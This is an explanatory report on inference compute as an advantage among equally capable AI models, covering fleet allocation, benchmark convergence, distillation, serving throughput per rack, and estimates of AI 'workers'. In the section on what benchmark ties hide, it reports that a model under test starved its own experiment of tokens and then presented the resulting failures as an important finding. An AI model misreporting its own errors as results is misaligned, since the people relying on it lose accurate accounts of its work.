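# Computing power as a lasting advantage when rival AI models are equally good

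## What is inference compute, and why might it matter more when rival models are alike?

Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished AI model, as opposed to training compute, which is used to make one. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model once, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. The result is essentially a very large file. Any machine with enough memory can load and run that file, so the developer can run as many copies of the model at once as its chips allow, whether one or a million. A copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, is called an agent.

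Once an AI model has been trained, its developer can run many copies of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while running a single copy takes only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run hundreds of copies of the model. Human skill can't be copied this way, so if a surgeon takes ten years to train, a hospital needs another ten years of training for each additional surgeon.

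A company's or country's fleet is all the AI chips it can put to work, and a developer divides its fleet among research, training and serving users. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a rough split of half for research experiments, a tenth for training the models themselves and 40% for inference. Training would then take about 17% of the compute used for research and training, which fits published figures fairly well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the money went on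 experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which again puts inference at 40%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. Inference's share may be falling, although the two estimates are based on different documents.

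Developers use inference compute to serve customers, but they also run finished models for themselves, to write code, plan experiments and produce training data. They count this internal use as research spending. A company with few customers can therefore still use a lot of inference compute. Internal use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

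### Three ways to spend it

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and the cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 copies of its model, each writing 100 tokens a second. If a typical task takes 60,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that comes before the answer, each copy finishes a task in ten minutes, and the company completes 600 tasks an hour. With twice as many chips, it could run 200 copies and complete 1,200 tasks an hour.

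The simplest way to use the new chips is to run 200 copies, which doubles the number of tasks, though each one takes as long as before.

The company can instead make its copies faster. This uses more chips per token, because a chip produces the most when it handles many copies' requests together, and a fast copy has to share its chip with fewer others. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers customers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed at a premium price, from the same model with no change in intelligence. OpenAI charges twice its standard rate for the fast mode of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. If we combine those two figures and use price as a crude guide to chips used, the doubled fleet produces the same 10,000 tokens a second as the old one, but from 40 copies writing 250 a second each. The company still finishes 600 tasks an hour, but each task takes four minutes.

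The remaining choice is to let each copy reason for longer. The company raises the token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one task, from 60,000 to 120,000. It again completes 600 tasks an hour, but each task takes longer, and the company hopes for better answers.

| Use of the fleet | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
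| Original fleet | 100 | 100 | 60,000 | 10 | 600 |
| Doubled, more copies | 200 | 100 | 60,000 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Doubled, faster copies | 40 | 250 | 60,000 | 4 | 600 |
| Doubled, more reasoning | 200 | 100 | 120,000 | 20 | 600 |

The most useful of these depends on the work. An insurer with a backlog of claims wants more copies of the model. A trading firm wants speed. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Jane Street, one such firm, has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6. Someone stuck on a hard proof would probably prefer longer reasoning.

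Real fleets are vastly larger than this one. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like China's Kimi K2.6. The range is wide because the total depends on context length, which is how much text the model must take into account as it writes. The number of chips is therefore only a rough guide to how much work they can do.

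### When rival models count as alike

Capability convergence means that several developers' best models perform about equally when given the same token budget. Suppose one model solves 70% of a set of problems with 50,000 tokens per problem, and a rival needs 500,000 tokens per problem to solve the same share. The two would look identical on a leaderboard, but they have not converged by this definition, because the rival matches the first model's score largely by using ten times as much computation, measured in tokens.

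Companies whose models perform equally well in this sense can still differ in who can use their models, how much revenue they earn, and what products they offer. A developer can keep its best model to itself, as Patel said the leading American companies were doing at the time of the interview, which leaves outsiders with a weaker model even if the developers are evenly matched. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but they still need chips to run it. Revenue can differ because, of two companies selling equally good models, the one with more chips can serve more customers. Products can differ even when the model is identical. Anthropic's standard and fast modes run the same model, but a customer who needs fast responses would not consider them equivalent.

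Why should convergence make inference compute matter more? Epoch AI offers a simple piece of algebra that helps. Let T be the compute spent on training a model, I the compute spent on running it, and f(T, I) the output. The group makes two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, so that

f(T, I) = g(T) × I,

where g(T) is the output that each unit of inference compute yields. And a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other: cutting training compute by a factor x leaves output unchanged if inference compute rises by a factor xᶜ. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, spends more on training in order to save on running. Drawing many answers and keeping the best does the reverse. Together the two assumptions make output proportional to I × Tᶜ. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so a developer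 that doubles both kinds of compute gets about four times the output.

Now compare two rivals, A and B. The ratio of their outputs is

(g of A ÷ g of B) × (I of A ÷ I of B).

A company with a better model can make up for having fewer chips. If its model produces four times as much per unit of inference compute, it needs only a quarter of its rival's chips to match the rival's output. When the models are equally good, the difference in output depends only on inference compute, so a company with ten times as much compute produces ten times as much output.

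Equal performance per token gives an equal g only if both rivals also use the same amount of computation per token, and a bigger model needs more. The doubling assumption is also generous. Epoch AI leaves out the effect of extra output on prices, lists linear scaling among its model's unrealistic assumptions, and notes that the tradeoff between training and inference holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

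### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a total held by one holder or a few, so it depends on which total is measured. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta still probably brought the share to less than half. Patel puts OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about 30% of the compute added during 2026. These estimates are compatible because Epoch AI counted all the compute in operation, while Patel counted only the new part. A developer's share of the compute in use can also differ from the share it owns. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts what each developer runs, whoever owns the chips, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed). Growth alone doesn't show concentration, because a company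 that triples its fleet while everyone else does the same keeps the same share.

Economists often boil a whole set of shares down to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, one squares each holder's percentage share and adds up the results:

- Ten holders with 10% each: 10 × 10² = 1,000
- Four holders with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%: 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

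The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each holder's percentage share, so a single holder with everything scores 10,000. American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives large holders most of the weight. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, between 10% and 15%, would contribute between 100 and 225 points.

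The index also depends heavily on who counts as a single holder. Five American companies with 10% each add 500 points in total, but if they are counted as one country with 50%, they add 2,500. Chip ownership that looks fairly dispersed to someone worried about companies can therefore look very concentrated to someone worried about states.

### The argument as five claims

The case for computing power as the decisive advantage runs through five claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

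1. Rival models converge. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Whether four months is "about equal" depends on how fast the field moves, and the claim fails if one developer pulls well clear of the rest.

2. Output then depends on inference compute. This fails if extra copies repeat each other's work, or sit waiting for a laboratory result or a manager's signature. It also weakens if some operators get far more out of their chips than others. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw compute grew only 2.6 times, so hardware totals miss a good part of what is going on.

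3. Output brings power, whether as money, scientific results, or military and political weight. Abundant output may instead become cheap, with most of the benefit going to the people who use it. Patel thinks that users do capture most of the value of AI today.

4. A few companies or states hold most of the inference compute. The estimate that five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 counts against a strong version of this for companies. It does not settle the matter for states, or for the firms that own the data centers.

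5. The same few keep it. Chips age, and rivals can build. Patel says the newest ones deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the generation before, which means that a large fleet loses its edge unless its owner keeps buying.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the United States, with about ten times China's compute, could field proportionally more "AI employees" even if Chinese models were just as good. Dylan Patel's version of the argument is about companies, and in it the developers that earn most from each unit of computing power outbid everyone else for more of it. His interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) adds that most of the world's labor, measured by work done, could end up inside two companies. Neither Patel assumes equally good models, though. In Dylan Patel's account,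 the leading companies can outbid others largely because their models are better, so his forecast would need a different basis if all the models were equally good.

The argument needs all five claims to be true, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But the claims are probably not independent. A company that turns output into money can spend the money on chips, so if the claim about power is true, the claim that the same few keep their lead becomes more likely.

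## Have the leading models become alike, and can they stay so if computing power is unequal?

In late 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score within a few points of one another on broad tests of ability. The best Chinese models score about as well as the American ones did three months earlier. These scores are decent evidence that rival models converge, but the gaps are wider on tests whose questions are private, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a real job.

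### The leading developers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60.

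These positions change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on October 27, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic's. Three weeks later, Google had a model that scored 60 and trailed by five, even though Anthropic had also improved. A gap of this size may reflect release dates more than any lasting difference in skill.

The leading models are even closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). In October, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166.

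Models with similar averages can still have different strengths. In October, six models from five developers each led at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

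These scores don't quite measure convergence as defined earlier, which requires equal performance at the same token budget. Claude Fable 5.2 used 275 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 73 million for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model that no other model beat on both score and tokens used. OpenAI's models were therefore ahead at most token budgets, and Anthropic led only at large ones.

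The amount spent on running a model can affect its score more than which developer made it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point difference is larger than any gap between the three leading developers.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into time by measuring how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177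 days behind.

Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the same figures roughly measure the gap between the two countries. They could overstate it, since a Chinese developer may have a better model that it hasn't published.

The lag has not shrunk much. Epoch AI first measured an average lag of three months and about 7 points on its own index, and then four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of five points on September 1. It also found that open-weight models trailed by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete.

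In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. But when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Harder and more private tests produce larger gaps. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the nine tests, a set of command-line tasks, but scored 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The revision made the tests both harder and more private, so we can't tell how much each change widened the gap.

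In *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because their questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models to familiar tests.

| Comparison | Measure | Date | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
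| Anthropic and OpenAI | Intelligence Index | November 2026 | about 3 | – |
| Anthropic and Google | Intelligence Index | November 2026 | 5 | – |
| Closed and open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index | early 2026, average | 8 | 4 months |
| Closed and open-weight | Intelligence Index | October 2026 | 12 | – |
| Closed and open-weight, cybersecurity only | Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2026 | 11 | 6–7 months |
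| Best American model (closed) and best Chinese open-weight model | Progress Index | December 2026 | 31 | 3 months |

Points on different indices are not comparable. Lags in months are easier to compare, but how much ability a month represents depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. When skills improve that fast, a lag of three or four months can mean the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

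### What a tie on benchmarks can hide

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

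Newer models still fell short in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index. In the October round, Epoch AI found that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best.

A model can also rank high overall and still be weak in some areas. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. Epoch AI's October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, so its results may not apply to other workplaces. But both tests suggest that a model's overall score is a poor guide to how useful it will be for a given job.

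Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks miss this partly because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train their models for the test. In Epoch AI's trial, the models were better at clearly defined work than at work that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

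Long jobs also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and another 95%, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The two look almost equal on a one-step test, but on a 50-step job the first succeeds about 36% of the time and the second about 8%.

Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became public and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, the real lag behind it would be closer to five months than three. But Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Artificial Analysis was testing Kimi K3.1 Pro at least eight days before Moonshot published its weights. The real lag is therefore longer than the public one only if the American companies hold their models back for longer than the Chinese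 developers do.

### Why small budgets might be enough

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that models should become more alike over time, even if some developers spend far more than others. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods. The leading developer pulls ahead at first, but the gap begins to close after some years.

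This happens because both models learn the same task, predicting the next token in a fixed body of human text. No model can do this perfectly, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. As a model approaches the best possible score, each further increase in computing power improves it less. The developer with more computing power nears that limit first and then has little room to improve, while the developer with less keeps catching up.

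In this account, people who want to run a model rather than train one catch up even faster, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling so quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on one widely used benchmark had narrowed sharply. Their evidence on small training budgets was inconclusive, and the gap there seemed constant or growing.

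This argument may not fully apply to today's models, because it assumes that everyone learns from the same fixed text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely, and synthetic data (examples that other models have produced). Neither method is obviously limited to the level of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds in these cases.

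They raise two further problems. First, a very small improvement in predicting text can correspond to a large gain in ability. For example, only a few tokens in a large collection depend on knowing arithmetic, but a model must learn arithmetic to predict them. Second, a slightly better model may win most direct contests, particularly if it can look for situations its opponent handles badly.

Even if the argument is right, it implies only that models become equally good. Someone with $1,000 might get a model nearly as good as the best one but be able to run very few copies of it.

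### How a larger fleet can produce a better model

Developers use chips to improve their models, but the first claim treats model quality and the number of chips as separate. In Dylan Patel's rough split, research and development together take 60% of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and both follow Patel's split. The larger has 60 units for research and development and the smaller has 6. Even if the smaller company put 90% of its compute into research and development, it would have only 9 units, less than a sixth of what its rival has. It would also have to turn away most of its customers and give up most of its revenue.

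Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. A company with enough chips to serve many users would collect more of that feedback.

A large fleet buys more experiments, so a developer can try more ideas and test them at a larger scale. It also buys more synthetic data and more reinforcement learning, and both of these consist largely of running an existing model. This is how inference compute can turn into a better model. Researchers call one version of the process iterated distillation and amplification, and it works like this:

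1. Take a model and give it far more computation per problem than it would normally have, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This is amplification, and it yields better answers than the model usually gives.
2. Keep the best answers.
3. Train a model to produce answers of that quality directly, with little computation. This is distillation.
4. Amplify the new model, which starts from a higher level, and repeat.

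In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the process with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network looked at a position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move in its practice games, the program explored about 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better move immediately. The improved network made the next searches stronger too.

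AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned without human games. DeepMind measured the finished program's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. With search, it reached 5,185. The network alone, choosing moves without search, reached 3,055. That was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using search. Training had given the network much of the skill that the older program needed search to achieve.

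A developer can try the same with a language model and, say, a million hard mathematics problems. If the model makes 100 attempts at each problem and writes 60,000 tokens per attempt, it writes six trillion tokens. The small company from the earlier example, whose 100 copies write 10,000 tokens a second between them, would need 19 years. A company with 100 times as many chips would need about ten weeks.

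Go suits this process unusually well because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming come fairly close, since a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. A business plan or a research design has no such check. If bad answers pass as good ones, the next model is trained on them, and repeating the process can make the mistakes worse. The gains may also shrink with each round. A larger fleet should therefore give its owner the biggest lead in model quality where answers are easy to check, and a smaller lead in the open-ended work that was hardest for models in Epoch AI's trial.

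### Why smaller fleets have kept up so far

Up to early 2026, companies with few chips were not falling steadily behind, as they should have been if more computing power reliably produced better models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 11 times as much. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap.

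Unless the estimates are badly wrong, the general improvement in training methods over time explains only part of Moonshot's elevenfold saving. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed to reach the same level by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, an elevenfold saving would take more than two years, and Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5.

Part of the reason may be that following takes less compute than leading. Most of a leading developer's research compute goes into finding out what works. Rivals can skip many of the failed experiments once they know that an approach succeeds, whether they learn this from a published paper, a departing employee or a finished product. This fits the earlier estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute but more than a fifth of MiniMax's, though MiniMax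 may just have had less money for experiments.

Rivals can also copy through distillation. A company buys or otherwise obtains answers from a competitor's better model and trains on those instead of amplifying its own model. The follower pays only for the tokens it collects, because the leader has already paid for the expensive search. Chinese developers could stay close this way with modest fleets of chips. Distillation would also help explain why open-weight models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, if the copied answers cover familiar kinds of questions more thoroughly than unfamiliar ones. But tuning models to the tests would produce the same pattern, so the benchmark results can't show how much copying takes place.

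A developer that copies a better model has to wait until that model is available, so it starts late. A model trained only on another model's answers will also usually not surpass it. The leader can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning and showing only the final answers, or by blocking customers who seem to be collecting training data.

The most effective defense would be to release nothing. A developer could still use its best model internally to run experiments and generate training data, and competitors would have no answers to copy. The developer would lose the revenue from selling access, which is a strong reason not to do this for long. But if the leading companies held their models back for a year or more, the lag would probably grow, and differences in computing power would matter more for the quality of the models themselves.

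## How many AI workers can a given stock of chips run?

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could run between 14 million and 570 million copies of a large Chinese model generating text at once. The number is lowest when each copy is processing a long document or a large codebase, and highest when its input is short. The equivalent number of human workers is even less certain, because one copy may do the work of several people or less than half the work of one. The ratio between two rivals' AI workforces is more certain than the size of either, because most of these uncertainties affect both sides equally when they do the same kind of work.

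### How chips serve a model

A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input, which includes the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The chips can process all the input tokens at the same time, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second stage, decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

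Chips take the same time to fetch a model's parameters whether they then generate a token for one user or for hundreds, so developers process many requests together in a batch. A few dozen chips holding one set of parameters can serve the whole batch. Each request counts here as a separate copy of the model because it is a separate piece of work.

Some of the work can't be shared between requests. During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for every input token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each request has its own cache, and the chips must read all of it to generate each new token.

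### How many requests fit on a rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could produce when running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The basic case assumes requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output.

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to fetch the parameters once, and about 869 milliseconds to fetch them 1,000 times, once per output token. Each request adds about half a millisecond for reading its own cache, and also needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, most of it for prefill.

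The rack can do both kinds of work at once. While it fetches data to write answers for one batch, its idle arithmetic circuits can read the input for the next. The time needed for a batch of B requests is therefore whichever of the two is longer:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

| Requests in the batch | Time (milliseconds) | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack |
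|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 | 384 | 667,000 |

Going from one request to 100 simultaneous requests barely slows each one, so the rack's output rises almost a hundredfold. Output stops rising at 869 requests, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and any further requests slow down the existing ones.

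Longer inputs lower this limit. A longer input has more tokens to process, and each takes more work because the model compares it with all the earlier ones. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches its maximum output at only 130 requests. The caches also grow with the input. At 128,000 tokens, each takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and 110 of them hold as much data as the model itself.

Most developers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples the speed of writing when memory is the bottleneck, but it doesn't speed up reading, so Epoch AI estimates the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

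Real chips fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The formula matched the tests best with chips running at 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, and losing another five milliseconds on each token. These corrections cut the estimate for a rack from over 600,000 tokens a second, with speculative decoding, to about 400,000. The largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so this figure is partly an extrapolation.

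### From tokens to copies

Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 48,000 racks of GB200 chips and their successor, the GB300, that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second. It treats 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed that users will accept. Dividing the totals by 35 gives about 14 million to 570 million copies that could run at once.

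| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies | Copies with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 57 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 17 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 1.4 million |

The number of AI workers a company can run may depend more on the type of work than on the number of chips. A small fleet of chips could run 57 million copies of a model answering short questions, four times as many as a fleet ten times its size could run on very long documents. This doesn't help the company with fewer chips if both companies are competing for the same work.

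These totals cover only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the world could run more copies than this.

Agents tend to need long inputs because they keep adding files, test results and their own earlier steps to what the model must read. Epoch AI puts the average coding request at around 25,000 tokens, though some sessions reach several hundred thousand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic that developers serve. The bottom rows of the table are therefore more relevant to AI workers than the top one.

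The bottom row is probably too low. Epoch AI assumed that the model reads every request from scratch, but an agent mostly sends back text that the model has already read. Quilici and colleagues found that systems could reuse the cache for more than 95% of the input. With 128,000 tokens of input, that would leave about 6,400 to process. The chips would still have to read the whole cache while writing, and operators would have to pay for the memory to store it. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that this rereading is adding to a shortage of memory chips.

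Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies a chip can run. SemiAnalysis measured GB200 chips running models in the Kimi K2 family. At 64 tokens a second per user, a chip processed 8,980 tokens a second in total. At 141 per user, the total fell to 733. Roughly doubling the speed of each copy thus cut the chip's output by a factor of 12 and the number of copies it could run by a factor of 27.

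The number of agents also depends on the chip's generation. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. In Nvidia's results, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents and an older H200 ran 1.4. The difference in arithmetic speed is much smaller, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents could run very different numbers of agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

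### Why a copy is not yet a worker

A copy of an AI model can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each copy can work as many hours as about 4.2 employees. But an hour of a copy's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared tokens instead of hours for Epoch AI. They made the conversion in two ways:

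- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second produces three million tokens in 24 hours, or as much as 12 or 13 people.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and one million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to eight million tokens. By this measure, the same copy does the work of between 0.4 and four people.

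The second method seems more reliable because it starts from finished tasks. A model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person would see at once, so counting its tokens as thoughts can overstate how much work it does.

Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about seven million digital workers in late 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They estimated that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which gives about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. Milkweed's *Compute as People* started from what customers pay for tokens and estimated only two workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the four million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 would run eight million workers, or about 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

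All these figures apply only to tasks models can already do. Even on those tasks, several things limit how useful a running copy is as a worker.

An agent often has to wait, for example while a program runs or a website loads. Its chips can work for other agents in the meantime, so waiting doesn't waste much of the fleet's capacity. But the wait makes each job take longer, and the system must either keep the agent's cache in memory or rebuild it later.

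Failed attempts use up capacity. If half of all attempts fail, the fleet needs about two attempts per finished task, which halves the number of workers. This assumes someone notices the failures. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, no result was good enough to use without revision.

Supervision takes people rather than chips. If a manager needs 15 minutes to check the equivalent of a day's work by one AI worker, the manager can check 32 workers in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 14 million AI workers would need about 440,000 managers who do nothing else. A company that can't find enough managers gains little from more chips unless it trusts its agents to work unchecked.

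In the long-context case, at 500 million tokens a second, the GB200 and GB300 chips generate about 43 trillion tokens a day. If a day of human work takes 2.5 million tokens, near the middle of the range for GPT-5, that is enough for roughly 17 million AI workers. If half the attempts fail, fewer than nine million remain. A tenth of the chips would provide fewer than 900,000. Changing the tokens per task or the failure rate would change both totals, but the larger fleet would still have ten times as many workers.

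### More thinking means fewer workers

The number of workers also depends on how long each one thinks. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach a certain level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Chips that could run 17 million workers would then run only 170,000.

Ord notes that we could also describe this as the same number of workers, each 100 times slower. Either way, the chips complete 1% as much work each day.

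Generating 100 times as many tokens in one long chain of reasoning may take more than 100 times as much computation. The reasoning becomes part of the context, so each new token takes more computation than the last. Making 100 separate attempts avoids this because each attempt stays short.

A developer can give some tasks more computation than others. If one task in 100 gets 100 times the usual computation and the rest get the normal amount, the total computation needed about doubles. The fleet then completes about half as many tasks, compared with 1% as many if every task got 100 times the usual amount. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much computation on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one.

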